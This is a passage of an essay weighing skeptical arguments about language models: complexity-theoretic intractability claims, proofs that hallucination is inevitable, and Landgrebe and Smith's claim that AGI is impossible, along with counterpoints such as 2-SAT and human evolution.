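Complexity theorists usually call a problem intractable when no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Most of the cases that arise in practice may still be easy. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Most theorists believe that no fast method works for all such lists. But if each condition mentions at most two variables, a known method always works quickly. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a program can follow chains of such implications and look for a contradiction. Guerzhoy compares the theorem about Dr Ingenia to calling one particular list hard because satisfiability in general is hard.

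Programs can also solve many very large satisfiability problems that don't have this simple form. Peng and colleagues note that this took decades of developing techniques that exploit features of the kinds of problem people actually have. So a patchwork of techniques can do well in practice on a problem that may have no fast general algorithm.

Peng and colleagues overlook this distinction when they suggest that language models fail at long multiplication partly because a single pass probably can't evaluate every large arithmetic circuit. Multiplication is in TC0, so its circuit is one of the easy ones.

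Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every language model must give some false answers. Such a proof puts all possible models in a list, then defines a function whose correct value for the *k*-th question differs from the answers of the first *k* models. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions. The same construction works for any list of computer programs that always give an answer, so it doesn't depend on how language models work. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities.

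A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions yet make few errors in use, the contrast in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). If a model answered every question of up to a million words correctly and every longer one incorrectly, hardly anyone would see a mistake.

The existence of people is another difficulty for claims that human-level intelligence is intractable for any physical process. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If that task were intractable, then either P equals NP, contrary to what most theorists believe, or people are the result of an astronomically unlikely accident. This argument counts against the broad claims but doesn't directly refute the theorem about Dr Ingenia, because evolution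 didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) rely less on complexity theory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they maintain that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. They attribute much of the rise in benchmark scores to flawed tests and to test questions that leaked into training data. But a system can solve the problems people solve without predicting their behaviour, and people can't predict one another very well either. Leaked answers also can't explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith could accept those proofs, since their claim is about acting in open-ended environments and mathematics has fixed rules. Their argument would then leave open how much of human reasoning a machine can match.
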